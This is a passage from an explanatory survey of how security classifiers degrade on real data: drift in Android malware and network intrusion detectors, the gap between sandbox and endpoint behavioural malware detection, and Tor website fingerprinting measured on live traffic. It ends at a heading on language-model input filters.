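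A random forest trained and tested on flows from 2021 had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.9999 for the same method on CIC-IDS2017. Its AUROC on the 2021 flows fell to 0.61 when it was trained on flows from 2011, and to 0.55, barely better than chance, when it was trained on flows from 2016. The AUROC of a neural network that combined convolutional and recurrent layers fell less, from 0.89 with training data from 2021 to 0.79 with data from 2011.

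Age alone cannot explain why the 2016 data were less useful than the 2011 data. January 2016 seems to have been unusual, since the published scores imply that 56 percent of its flows carried an anomaly label, compared with 72 percent in 2011 and 74 percent in 2021. Adding older data did not reliably help. The neural network did worse when trained on all three years than on 2021 alone.

Those shares are far higher than any plausible rate of attacks. The labels come from four automatic detectors, each run with three settings, and the benchmark combines everything they marked as anomalous, suspicious or merely worth noting into one class. Nobody confirmed that these flows were attacks. A classifier trained on these labels learns to imitate the detectors, so its score may fall because the traffic changed or because the detectors flagged different things in 2021. The random split within each year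 also inflates the 0.90. MAWIFlow is good evidence that traffic on a real link changes enough to break a classifier, but weaker evidence of how many attacks an old detector would miss.

### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

The LAMDA dataset of Haque and colleagues contains just over a million Android apps, dated 2013 to 2025 but with none from 2015. The researchers trained four types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year as a test of performance on familiar data. These are the results for LightGBM, averaged over the years in each period:

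| Test apps | F1 | Missed malware | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

As with Drebin, the classifier missed more and more malware while its false-positive rate stayed low. An operator who watched only the number of false alarms would have thought the classifier was improving.

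The decline was uneven. Judging from the published spread around the 2016–2017 average, F1 was nearly 90 percent on apps from 2016 and only about 30 percent on apps from 2017. Scores recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022, then fell sharply between 2023 and 2024. Newer malware can evidently resemble the training data more closely than slightly older malware does.

The latest scores are hard to interpret because the researchers found only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025, against more than 44,000 harmless apps in each year. They had aimed for equal numbers of each. At the period's average false-positive rate of 1.3 percent, a detector would raise about 580 false alarms on the 2025 apps, so its F1 would be about 7 percent even if it found all 23 malicious ones. The F1 for 2018 to 2025 therefore reflects both drift and a changing base rate, and the average share of missed malware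 gives the 23 malicious apps from 2025 as much weight as the 41,648 from 2022.

The amount of drift also depends on the dataset. On API Graph, an older Android dataset, LightGBM trained on apps from 2012 had an F1 of 0.86 on apps from 2013, 0.67 on those from 2014 and 0.68 on those from 2015 to 2018. A method for coping with drift that works on one dataset may not work as well on another. CADE, which detects inputs unlike the training data, had an F1 of 0.89 on API Graph and 0.44 on LAMDA.

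### What retraining recovers

Kan and colleagues measured how much of the loss an operator could recover by retraining every month. In the most labor-intensive version, someone labels every new app and adds it to the training data. Active learning reduces this work by labeling only the apps with the least certain predictions, because these are likely to change the classifier's decisions most.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over 48 months | Drebin AUT | DeepDrebin AUT |
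|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1 percent of the apps produced nearly half the improvement of labelling all of them. Even with every app labelled, both classifiers stayed a little below their cross-validation scores, because each month included malware not seen in earlier months.

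The study cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1 percent of the apps in the study's sample would take half a day a month (about 42 labels), labelling a quarter would take 13 days, and labelling all of them would take 52 days. AndroZoo holds more than 22 million apps, and a company that receives a larger stream than the study's sample would need more labels if the same percentages applied. Nobody knows whether they would, because a larger stream might just contain more variants of the same families.

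Developers can also change the share of malware in the training data without labelling more apps. Kan and colleagues set aside the last four months of the training year, tried different shares of malware in the rest and kept the one with the best AUT on those four months. The chosen share was 20 percent for DeepDrebin, whose AUT over the test years rose from 0.49 to 0.53. For Drebin it was 55 percent, which raised the AUT only from 0.50 to 0.51 and nearly quadrupled the number of false positives. Classifiers can also set uncertain apps aside, which requires no retraining, but an analyst must then review them.

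Retraining on new data alone can make a model worse at detecting old malware. Haque and colleagues updated a neural network one year at a time and averaged its F1 over all the years. The 2025 update, which contained almost no malware, lowered the score of a network trained on each year's apps in turn from 82.5 to 72.7 percent. After the same update, a network that also kept a store of 200 older apps scored 80.6 percent, and one retrained from scratch on everything scored 88.5 percent.

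Keeping a well-chosen selection of old samples takes fewer resources than retraining on everything. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes MADAR, which does this by storing a mixture of typical and unusual samples. *ADAPT* aims to reduce the need for labels by training the model on its own predictions for new data. This risks reinforcing the model's mistakes, particularly on malware that an ageing model confidently classifies as harmless, which is the malware it most needs to learn to detect.

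### Dates and labels

All these measurements depend on knowing when a program appeared. For Android, Kan and colleagues used the date that AndroZoo records for each app's code. They compared it with the date on which VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs, first received the app. The two dates matched for all 25,000 apps they checked.

Windows files are harder to date because malware authors can set a file's timestamp to anything. Ponte and colleagues had 125,921 files for their later test and could place only 43,504 of them in a period between 2019 and 2022. They looked for better dates on VirusTotal and found a third of those files there. But 45 percent of the files they found had been first submitted after the dataset's creator collected them, so the submission date could not be when they first appeared, and the researchers went back to the timestamps.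 Wrong dates mix old and new malware within a period, which can hide real drift or show swings that never happened.

Labels usually come from VirusTotal as well. The Android studies count an app as harmless if no antivirus program flags it and as malicious if at least four do. They leave out apps with one to three detections, about 9 percent of AndroZoo. A deployed detector has to classify those apps too, and they are probably harder than average. Raising the malware cut-off from four detections to ten would remove 58 percent of the malware in LAMDA.

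Antivirus verdicts change over time. When Haque and colleagues rechecked the apps they had labelled malicious, 5.2 percent of those from 2017 no longer had any detections, compared with less than 1 percent in most other years. LightGBM's score also collapsed on the 2017 apps. Unstable labels may have contributed, but they cannot explain most of the drop, because the classifier missed far more than 5 percent of the malware. The researchers also repeated the test with only the malware that exactly four antivirus programs had flagged, then exactly five, and so on up to 13. The scores fell steeply over time in every case.

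The rule that training data must be older than test data applies to the apps but not to their labels. Kan and colleagues cite evidence that VirusTotal's verdicts settle after about a year, and they used settled verdicts throughout. A company that retrained in February 2015 would have had only the early verdicts on January's apps, some of them wrong. The gains from monthly retraining are therefore those an operator could achieve with prompt and correct labels.

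## Malware detectors taken from the sandbox to users' computers

In a security product, the classifier that monitors a program's behaviour is the last check. It runs on users' own computers, where Kaya and colleagues found that detection fell from about 95 to about 17 percent.

### The path of a suspicious file

Suppose an employee receives a program as an email attachment. If it matches no signature and isn't on any list of known files, a static classifier scores it without running it, using features such as the functions it imports. The detector blocks the file if the score is very high and clears it if the score is very low.

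If the score falls in between, the program runs when the employee opens it, and a behavioural detector monitors its actions. By then any malware is already active, so the product has to stop it and repair the damage. Running every undecided file in a sandbox first would avoid this, but Kaya and colleagues consider the delay unacceptable. The detector therefore has to classify endpoint traces (recordings of programs running on users' computers), although developers usually train it on sandbox traces.

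Vendors do not publish the details of these chains. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built an open one from 236 signatures, a static classifier and a neural network. The network analyses traces of files run in an emulator, a program that imitates Windows. They tested the chain on about 37,000 files, leaving out those the emulator could not process. In the faster versions, signatures correctly classified about 13 percent of the files and the static classifier made the final decision on about 80 percent, which left about 7 percent for the neural network. One of these versions caught about 96 percent of the malware at a false-positive rate of about 1 percent. Detection got worse when more files went to the neural network, because it was less accurate than the static classifier.

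The excluded files may be a large share of the total. When the behavioural model in an earlier chain, *SLIFER* (2024), had to process every file, emulation failed for 39 percent of the files in one dataset and 45 percent in another.

### Detection on users' computers

The endpoint traces come from a dataset that Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues studied in *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2021). An antivirus vendor recorded the traces on customers' computers in more than 100 countries. Kaya and colleagues used about a million traces of 26,000 Windows programs from January to July 2018. About 900 of the programs were malware, and the vendor's earlier checks had been inconclusive for all 26,000.

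For comparison, the team collected traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American. They used reports made at the time, because malware from 2018 may behave differently today, for instance if the servers it depends on have shut down. They converted all the traces to one format, trained on programs first seen before April 2018, and tested on later ones.

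The team tried three kinds of neural network. The simplest, which counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace, did best on users' computers. The table gives its recall at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, using the Chinese sandbox.

| Training traces | Test traces | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | 93.2% |
| Sandbox | Same sandbox, with the endpoint mix of malware families | 63.2% |
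| Sandbox | Endpoint | 16.7% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | 49.5% |
| Sandbox, with improved training | Endpoint | 21.6% |
| Endpoint, with improved training | Endpoint | 51.8% |

The first figure rises to 95.0 percent if the team picks the model versions that do best in that sandbox. Much of the loss appears even when a detector moves from one sandbox to another, since the detector in the first row caught only 63.5 percent of malware in the American sandbox.

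The endpoint test set contains roughly 400 malicious and 8,100 benign programs. A detector with 16.7 percent recall would flag about 70 of the malicious programs, along with about 80 benign ones. The detector trained on endpoint traces would flag about 200 malicious programs with the same number of false alarms.

Even 16.7 percent is optimistic for a developer who has only sandbox data. There was too little endpoint malware for a separate validation set, so the team chose the 20 best versions of each model by their scores on the endpoint test set and averaged their results. Choosing by scores in the training sandbox instead gave 11.2 percent, and using the other sandbox gave 13.9 percent. The team also set the threshold using the endpoint test data, which a developer could not do before launch.

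Sandbox tests can also rank detectors badly. When the team ranked more than 100 versions of the simplest model, their order in the training sandbox had a correlation of only 0.03 with their order on users' computers. For the other sandbox, the correlation was 0.45. On the public leaderboard that Kaya and colleagues maintain, the detector with 51.8 percent recall on endpoint traces has only 10.0 percent recall in the Chinese sandbox, so anyone choosing a detector by its results in that sandbox would have rejected the most useful one.

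### What the endpoint figures measure

The 17 percent is the detection rate of the last stage alone, not of the whole product. Any stage can block a file, so malware gets through only if every stage misses it. In an example from Kaya and colleagues, the early stages catch 95 percent of malware and the last, behavioural stage catches 80 percent of the rest, so the product catches 99 percent. If the last stage caught only 17 percent, the product would catch 95.9 percent, and if it caught 49 percent, the product would catch 97.5 percent. That small difference in the total means almost 40 percent fewer missed malicious programs. The false-positive rate of 1 percent likewise applies only to the benign programs that reach the last stage.

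The dataset may also make the last stage look worse than it is. The vendor's existing behavioural detector stopped some malware while it was running. Avllazagaj and colleagues kept only programs that ended normally, so the malware in the data had evaded that detector too. A new detector in its place would also encounter the malware that the old one stopped, and would probably catch a larger share overall.

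The detectors need complete traces, so they can classify a program only after it has finished running. By then, ransomware may have encrypted the user's files. A detector that classified programs earlier would have less information, and Kaya and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for earlier detection.

All the endpoint traces come from one vendor's customers and span six months, which is too short to measure drift over years. The recordings cover only Windows and contain no network activity. Another vendor's signatures would catch different malware and so leave different malware for the last stage of its detector, so the exact percentages may not apply to its product.

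### Selection by the earlier stages

The earlier stages, signatures and static analysis, lower the behavioural detector's recall by removing the easier malware. Suppose the detector catches 99 percent of 900 ordinary malicious programs and 50 percent of 100 difficult ones, for an overall recall of 94 percent. If the earlier stages remove 890 of the ordinary programs, the detector receives 10 ordinary and 100 difficult ones, and its recall falls to 54 percent.

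Kaya and colleagues estimated this effect by changing the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to match the endpoint data. Recall fell from 93.2 to 63.2 percent, although the traces still came from the sandbox. "Generic" malware, which antivirus programs cannot assign to a family, made up 23.8 percent of the endpoint malware but only 4.8 percent of the sandbox malware. Even in the sandbox, the detector caught only 38.4 percent of it. The different mix of families therefore accounts for about 30 points of the lost recall, and the move to users' computers accounts for another 46.

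The 30 points may be too low, because the test kept the sandbox collection's benign programs. The early stages also leave difficult benign programs undecided. Updates to Microsoft's antivirus software made up nearly 8 percent of the benign endpoint test programs, and they change sensitive parts of a computer much as malware does. When these updates were the only benign programs in the test, the endpoint-trained detector's AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.626. The sandbox test set contained only two of these updates.

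The choice of samples also affects comparisons between static and behavioural detectors. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) used 67,000 malware samples from 670 families and found that static features worked better than behavioural ones, and that adding behavioural features to static ones helped only slightly. Kaya and colleagues object that more than 20 antivirus programs recognised 93 percent of that malware, and that the benign programs came from a trusted source. A behavioural detector can add little on files that static methods already classify well.

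*SLIFER* avoids part of this objection by placing the behavioural stage last. That stage still helped very little, raising recall from 88 to 89 percent on one dataset and leaving it at 94 percent on another. But the study counted files that crashed the emulator as benign, so the result reflects the emulator's failures as well as the classifier's.

A benchmark can also imitate selection for the static stage. *EMBER2024* includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus program on VirusTotal detected at first. At least five unrelated products detected each file in a scan a month or more later. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the benchmark's own classifier detects 94.5 percent of malware in the ordinary test set at a 1 percent false-positive rate, and far less in the challenge set. The challenge set has no matching collection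 of difficult benign files, so it can reveal missed malware but not additional false alarms.

### Behaviour that varies between computers

The same program can do different things on different computers. The worm Ramnit, for example, tries to gain administrator rights through a flaw in some versions of Windows 7. The attempt creates many mutexes, which are locks that programs use to coordinate their work. If Ramnit already has administrator rights, or runs on another version of Windows, it skips this step. A detector trained on a Windows 7 sandbox might treat the mutexes as the main sign of the worm and miss it on computers where it doesn't create them.

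Avllazagaj and colleagues measured how much a program's behavior varied between runs, using 7.6 million traces from 5.4 million computers. For each program, they counted the actions in every run within a week and calculated the interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles. The median interquartile range was 59 actions for malware and 8 for benign programs.

They also tested how well the file names in one trace would identify the same malware elsewhere, after removing names that benign programs used. Names from one computer covered 82 percent of the malware's other runs on average, and names from three covered about 90 percent. Adding more computers increased coverage only slightly. For file paths, coverage levelled off only after about seven computers. These results apply to programs that ran on at least ten computers, which excludes malware that produces a new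 file for every victim.

Sandbox traces vary much less than traces from users' computers. Kaya and colleagues measured the distance between two traces by how well they compress together. For the WannaCry ransomware family, the average distance was 0.16 between traces within the Chinese sandbox, 0.44 between traces from different users' computers, and 0.67 between sandbox traces and those from users' computers.

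Benign programs also behave differently in a sandbox than when people use them. On users' computers, the launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloaded a long list of files or started a game. In one sandbox it only downloaded files, and in the other it wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. A model trained on the sandbox traces therefore has no examples of the launcher starting a game.

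### Features that exist only in the sandbox

In the American sandbox, the music program Spotify appeared in the traces of 3 percent of the training programs, all of them malware. The operator had probably installed it to make the machine resemble an ordinary computer. Some malware attaches its code to whatever programs it finds, so it altered Spotify, while the benign programs did not. On users' computers, Spotify appeared in the traces of 0.2 percent of programs, none of them malware.

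The Chinese sandbox produced a similar shortcut. Sogou Explorer, a Chinese web browser, appeared in 9 percent of the sandbox's traces, again only those of malware. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such features. Attaching code to another program is malicious behaviour, but the classifier can learn the program's name instead of the behaviour.

Sandboxes also lack things that real computers have. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) found 12 traces of AI tools, such as settings folders for coding assistants, on its three reference computers but none of them in seven current sandboxes. Malware could use their absence to recognise a sandbox, but it would then also stay inactive on many real computers without AI tools.

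Malware that recognises a sandbox often stops early and leaves a short trace. The classifier learns to treat short traces as a sign of malware, which raises its score in the sandbox. On users' computers, short traces are no more likely than longer ones to come from malware. About 20 percent of the endpoint traces had fewer than ten actions, and the tested version of the detector had a recall of 15 percent on those, compared with 20 percent overall.

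To check the role of evasion, Kaya and colleagues separated nine malware families whose traces were shorter in the sandbox than on users' computers from 21 families without this pattern. In the sandbox, the detector caught 89.8 percent of the first group and 83.0 percent of the second. On users' computers, it caught a smaller share of the first group (20.4 percent) than of the second (23.3 percent). This second comparison is weak because the first group had only 49 programs on users' computers, of which the detector caught about ten. The sandbox comparison used about 2,900 programs per group, but the two groups of families may also differ in other ways.

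Longer sandbox runs would probably not solve the problem. In *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) ran 100,000 samples and found that 98 percent of the code they observed running did so within the first two minutes. Yet the samples typically ran only 10 to 40 percent of their code. More of it might run under different conditions, such as another version of Windows or a user clicking on menus.

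### Uncertain labels

Files that reach the last stage are also harder to label. In the endpoint test set, between one and 19 antivirus programs flagged 27.7 percent of the files. Many earlier studies discarded such borderline files, as the Android studies did. When Kaya and colleagues discarded them too, the endpoint-trained detector's recall rose from 49.5 to 66.9 percent.

The team labelled a file malicious if more than five antivirus programs flagged it. Six of the 19 Roblox programs in the training data met this threshold, but none of the 29 in the test data did. The detector trained on endpoint data gave the Roblox test traces an average score of 40 percent, compared with about 15 percent for benign traces in general.

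Old and new labels agreed for 97 percent of the endpoint training programs, and the team concluded that label noise had little effect on its measurements. The team may have been too confident, because the labels disagreed for about 500 of the 17,000 programs, which is as many as all the malicious programs in the training set.

### How much better training recovered

For the detector trained on endpoint traces, Kaya and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels with graded ones. If *d* antivirus programs flag a file, its label is

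y = min((d/20)^0.75, 1)

A file with six detections gets a label of about 0.41 instead of 1, so training pushes the model less strongly toward classifying it as certain malware. Labeling files this way raised recall from 49.5 to 50.6 percent.

Changing the mix of malware families to match the endpoint training data raised the sandbox-trained detector's recall from 16.7 to 20.0 percent. Giving every family equal weight instead lowered it to 15.9 percent.

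They then trained both detectors to give similar internal representations to two traces of the same program from different environments. If enc(x) is the list of numbers that represents trace x, the training loss becomes

L = L_classification − α × average cos(enc(x₀), enc(x₁))

where x₀ and x₁ are the two traces and α sets the strength of the second term. The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction, so differences between them increase the loss. The method should discourage the model from using Spotify as a clue, because Spotify appears in only one sandbox. Recall rose to 21.6 percent for the sandbox-trained detector and to 51.8 percent for the endpoint-trained one.

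The last gain, from 50.6 to 51.8 percent, amounts to about five malicious programs. The team also chose the best α on the test set, so some of these small gains may be due to chance. Letting the detector reject unfamiliar traces raised recall to about 26 percent, but only by rejecting two-thirds of the malware.

Adding endpoint data had a clearer benefit. In a separate experiment, recall was 35 percent with a quarter of the training programs, 41 percent with half and 46 percent with all of them. Vendors have far more data, so they can probably exceed 52 percent. Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data alone would raise recall to the sandbox level, but three data points are too few to settle the question.

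### Replications and newer detectors

Kaya and colleagues cannot share the endpoint traces, but they offer to test other researchers' detectors on them. All six entries on their leaderboard are their own. The newer detectors described here use sandbox or emulator traces, so the measured size of the gap still depends on one dataset.

Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, tried to avoid sandbox-specific features by having a language model write the detection rules. The idea is that a language model can identify Spotify as a popular music service, so it will not treat the name as a sign of malware. The model read sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious programs and wrote 13,998 rules describing suspicious behaviour. The team discarded any rule that failed basic checks or matched one of about 7,000 benign programs, leaving 8,648. David Wagner worked on both this study and the endpoint study.

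The rules alone caught 94.2 percent of later malware, with a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent. The full system, which also uses a static classifier and the language model's own verdict, caught 96.4 percent with a false-positive rate of 0.03 percent. Because the main test used files from 2019 and 2020, which may have been in the language model's training data, Saul and colleagues repeated the procedure with malware from 2026. The rules caught 93.9 percent of it.

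All these tests used sandbox reports. Most of the malware that the rules missed had very short reports, because the programs had crashed or apparently detected the sandbox. The same malware might do more on a user's computer, but benign programs there may also do things that don't appear in the 7,000 sandbox reports. The false-positive rate is therefore at least as uncertain as the recall.

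## Website fingerprinting measured on live Tor traffic

Tor is an anonymity network that sends web traffic through three volunteer-run relays, with a layer of encryption for each. The entry relay receives the user's internet address and the exit relay receives the website's, but no relay receives both. Encryption does not hide how much data travels, in which direction or when. Someone who watches the connection between a user and the entry relay, such as an internet provider or the relay's operator, can train a classifier to guess the website from these patterns. Researchers call this website fingerprinting. The classifier's input is a trace, which lists the direction and sometimes the time of up to 5,000 of Tor's fixed-size packets, called cells.

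Unlike an intrusion detector, a website fingerprinting classifier is used to attack, so an inflated score overstates the danger to Tor's users rather than how well they are protected. It could also lead Tor's developers to adopt defences that slow the network down for little benefit.

### What laboratory tests leave out

Nobody can label traces at the entry relay, because the site's name is encrypted there. Researchers therefore usually program a browser to visit a list of sites through Tor and record its traffic. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, surveyed 28 datasets and found similar weaknesses in all of them. These simplifications hide several kinds of shift:

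| In the laboratory | On the live network | Shift it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One automated browser, with fixed settings | Many browser versions, languages and connections | Covariate shift: the same site produces unfamiliar traces |
| Home pages, loaded one at a time | Inner pages, several tabs, interrupted visits | Covariate shift |
| A few sites, visited equally often | A vast number of sites, most of them rarely visited | Label shift, and concept shift where an unknown site produces the same pattern as a monitored one |
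| Training and test data from the same days | Pages that change all the time | Data drift, including concept drift |

Some experimental simplifications put the attacker at a disadvantage. Mitseva and Panchenko point out in *Stop, Don't Click Here Anymore* that people often visit several pages of one site, which gives a classifier more information than a single page does.

Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, were the first to measure how much such simplifications matter. They crawled the same pages twice with one condition changed, such as the browser version or the location, then trained classifiers on the first crawl and tested them on the second. Some changes lowered accuracy by up to 70 percent. They also examined the browsing of 80 people doing paid office work. Home pages of the 10,000 most popular sites made up about 6 percent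 of this browsing, and other pages on those sites made up 68 percent. These people were not using Tor, and Tor users may behave differently.

In *Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale* (2016), Panchenko, Lanze and colleagues replaced the usual home pages with more than 300,000 pages of many kinds, drawn from sources such as links on Twitter and the traffic of a Tor exit relay. No existing classifier, including their own, could reliably pick out a single page among that many. Recognising a website from any of its pages was easier. They also criticised the earlier study for ignoring attackers who train on several browser versions. Such attackers would still face drift, since accuracy in that study fell by 40 percent within ten days and almost to zero after 90 days.

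### One week at an exit relay

Both studies still relied on crawled traffic. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) was the first study to test an attack on the traffic of real Tor users. The researchers ran an exit relay, which receives the name of each site because it has to look up the site's address. An attacker could collect labelled training data in the same way and then use a classifier trained on it at an entry relay.

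The team adapted an attack called Triplet Fingerprinting. Its neural network turns each trace into a list of 64 numbers, so that traces from the same site get similar lists. The classifier stores the average list for each monitored site and compares each new trace's list with these averages. It assigns the trace to the site with the nearest average, or labels it "unmonitored" if none is close enough. For each visit, the software made its prediction before using the true label to update the average, so it never tested on a trace it had already trained on.

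In one week of July 2020, the relay observed 3.9 million traces from 671,149 sites. The classifier was more than 95 percent accurate when it monitored five popular sites, but less than 80 percent accurate with 25 and less than 60 percent with 100.

Accuracy overstates how well the classifier identifies monitored sites here, because it also counts visits correctly labelled "unmonitored". With the full set of popular sites, the classifier correctly labelled more than 70 percent of the visits to monitored sites, but only about half of all the monitored-site labels it assigned were correct.

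Results were much worse for less popular sites. The team selected 1,000 sites of varying popularity, and 307 of them had visits during the test. The classifier missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 of the 307. Average accuracy was still about 55 percent, close to the figure for the popular sites, because the classifier recognised nearly all of the more than 15,000 visits to a single site. The team suspected that these visits were automatic checks for browser updates, but could not confirm this because of its own privacy precautions.

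### Crawled and genuine training data

In April 2021, Cherubin and colleagues spent another week comparing classifiers trained on different data. They trained one on crawls of 1,000 web addresses, each visited ten times, one on genuine traffic from the relay, and one on both. They tested each classifier on detecting visits to any of five monitored sites among 1.2 million genuine traces. Average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.03 with crawled data and 0.52 with genuine data. Adding crawled data to the genuine data did not improve the score.

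These figures are for the best of ten random sets of five sites. Even with genuine training data, average precision was only 0.11 for the fourth-best set and 0.02 for the sixth, so the choice of sites mattered about as much as the choice of training data. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of more realistic training data from the effect of having more of it. The crawl supplied ten visits per page, whereas each monitored site had at least 100 genuine visits during the week, and the classifier kept learning from them.

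### How to evaluate on data nobody may keep

Some Tor users would be in danger if anyone found out what they read. The team designed the measurement so that it never learned which sites people visited:

1. The relay replaced each site's name with a keyed hash, a string that is always the same for the same site but that nobody can link to the name without the key. An ordinary hash would be too weak, because anyone could hash a list of known sites and look for matches. The team destroyed the key afterwards.
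2. The software processed each trace within seconds and then deleted it. To update a site's average *m* after *n* visits with a new list *v*, it calculated m + (v − m)/(n + 1), which requires only the old average and the count.
3. The models never left the machine that ran the relay. The team destroyed them at the end and kept only aggregate results.
4. At the entry relay, which knows users' addresses, the classifier processed only visits by the team's own crawler.
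5. The team tested its modified software in a simulated network and sent its plan to the Tor Research Safety Board, an outside group. The reviewers considered the remaining risk small, since an intruder would have had to break into the machine during the experiment.

The neural network was a partial exception to the second step. To train it, the team collected a day's traces from 100 sites and held them in memory.

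Researchers could use the same design for other sensitive data if the correct label arrives with each input, as a site's name does at an exit relay. It would suit intrusion detection less well, because labels arrive late and the operator would have to store at least the classifier's decisions until then.

If researchers destroy all the traffic they record, nobody can repeat the experiment or try a new classifier on the same data. Jansen and colleagues stored traces instead. Over 13 weeks in 2023, their eight exit relays recorded a random sample of 13.9 million circuits (paths through three relays) to 1.14 million sites. They hashed the site names with a secret value that they later destroyed, left out exact dates, and encrypted every record with a public key while keeping the private key offline. An ethics board and the Tor board reviewed the plan. Other researchers can request the dataset,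 called GTT23.

Storing traces is riskier because someone who had recorded a user's connection in the same weeks could try to match it to a trace in the dataset, although a match would reveal only a hashed name.

The real traffic in GTT23 also differs greatly from crawled traffic. Half of the circuits carried no more than 25 cells, or about 10 kilobytes, which is far too little for a typical web page. About 80 percent of the sites appeared only once, so an attacker with this dataset would have a single example of each of those sites.

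### From the exit relay to the entry relay

A real attacker would classify traces at the entry, where delays along the circuit have changed the timing and sometimes the order of the cells. Cherubin and colleagues measured this effect by recording their own crawler's visits at both ends of the circuit. They trained on exit traces and assumed that users visited only monitored sites.

| Monitored sites | Accuracy at the exit | Accuracy at the entry |
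|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.2% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 76.2% | 65.1% |
| 750 | 52.2% | 34.1% |

The results from the exit relay are therefore an upper bound for this classifier but not for every attacker, since someone who did not care about users' safety could store traces for months and train larger models on them. The team concluded that an attacker probably cannot monitor more than about 5 to 25 sites, but that an attack on a few chosen sites may succeed. Juarez and colleagues noted that an attacker who targets one person has a further advantage, because they may be able to copy that person's browser settings and connection.

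In *CELLSHIFT*, Jansen (2026) recovered part of the accuracy lost at the entry by adjusting timestamps recorded at the exit to estimate when each cell passed the entry relay. A round trip between the user and the exit crosses six links, so if it takes time T, each link takes about T/6. The entry relay is two links from the exit, so the method moves the timestamp T/3 later for a cell travelling to the user and T/3 earlier for a cell coming from the user. Jansen also varied the delays to create more training examples.

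With these changes, the accuracy of a neural network called Deep Fingerprinting rose from 46 to 70 percent on 100 popular sites from GTT23, and from 79 to 90 percent on crawled traffic. The 70 percent figure still overstates how well the attack would work, because the test included no visits to other sites. The test also used exit traces with adjusted timestamps, since no labelled entry traces of real users exist.

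### Disagreement in recent studies

Other recent work supports the view that laboratory scores are far too high. In *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025), Deng, Chen and colleagues criticise most studies for testing a single scenario. They found that attacks with over 90 percent accuracy in controlled tests are hard to apply when realistic conditions combine. Lantern, an online collection of research findings, summarises a 2026 paper that compared scripted browsing with browsing by people. Several classifiers scored above 98 percent on scripted traffic, but those trained on scripted traffic fell below 10 percent on human traffic. When classifiers were trained on human traffic, accuracy still dropped by 30 to 40 percent for people whose browsing was not in the training data.

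Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, concluded that website fingerprinting remains highly effective. They ran an entry relay and used real users' traffic as background without trying to learn its destinations. They monitored 103 pages that real users were unlikely to visit, from sites outside the 10,000 most popular. A crawler in Australia supplied the training visits to these pages, and one in Canada supplied the test visits. The Deep Fingerprinting classifier identified 92.2 percent of the monitored visits, with a precision of 95.6 percent.

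That precision assumes ten background visits for every monitored one. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.34 percent. At the same threshold, precision would fall to about 21 percent with 1,000 background visits per monitored visit, the ratio Wang used in earlier work.

The study is better evidence about false alarms than about recall, because crawlers made all the monitored visits. The background traces all came from the relay's other users, so the classifier could have rejected some of them because they did not resemble crawler traffic. The measured false-positive rate may therefore be too low. The team trimmed the start and end of each trace to remove such clues, but sending the same crawlers to unmonitored pages and counting the false alarms would have been a stronger check.

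Shadbeh and colleagues offer three possible reasons why their attack succeeded where the 2022 attack struggled. The earlier classifier was trained at the exit, used one label for all pages of a site, and sometimes had as few as ten examples per site. They doubt that the exit position was the main cause, because *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) used network simulations to convert exit traces into entry traces, and the median F1 score was still only 0.35. But Jansen later found that test traces from this simulation were less like real entry traces than the unconverted exit traces were, so the low score does not rule out the exit position as a major cause.

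The two sides agree that laboratory results can be a poor guide to which attack is best. Robust Fingerprinting, which relies on timing, had an F1 score of 0.964 on a standard crawled dataset, the highest of the five attacks that Shadbeh and colleagues tested. When they trained it on visits from Australia and tested it on visits from Canada, it scored 0.046, apparently because the two connections differed in delay by about 150 milliseconds. Deep Fingerprinting, which uses only the direction of cells, scored 0.939 in the same test. Over six months on one connection, however, Robust Fingerprinting's score fell less, from 0.972 to 0.754, while Deep Fingerprinting's fell from 0.967 to 0.685.

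Tor has also changed since the 2022 study's measurements. Conflux, a feature its developers added to reduce congestion, splits a page's traffic between two circuits with different entry relays. An attacker running one of these relays often sees less than half of the page. In tests with Conflux, Deep Fingerprinting's score fell to 0.379. The protection is weaker against a relay with a fast connection, because Conflux sends more traffic over the faster circuit. When Shadbeh and colleagues added 128 milliseconds of delay to competing entry relays, Robust Fingerprinting identified 88 percent of monitored visits at a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. Conflux doesn't protect against the user's internet provider, which sees the traffic on both circuits.

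## Filters that screen the inputs of language models

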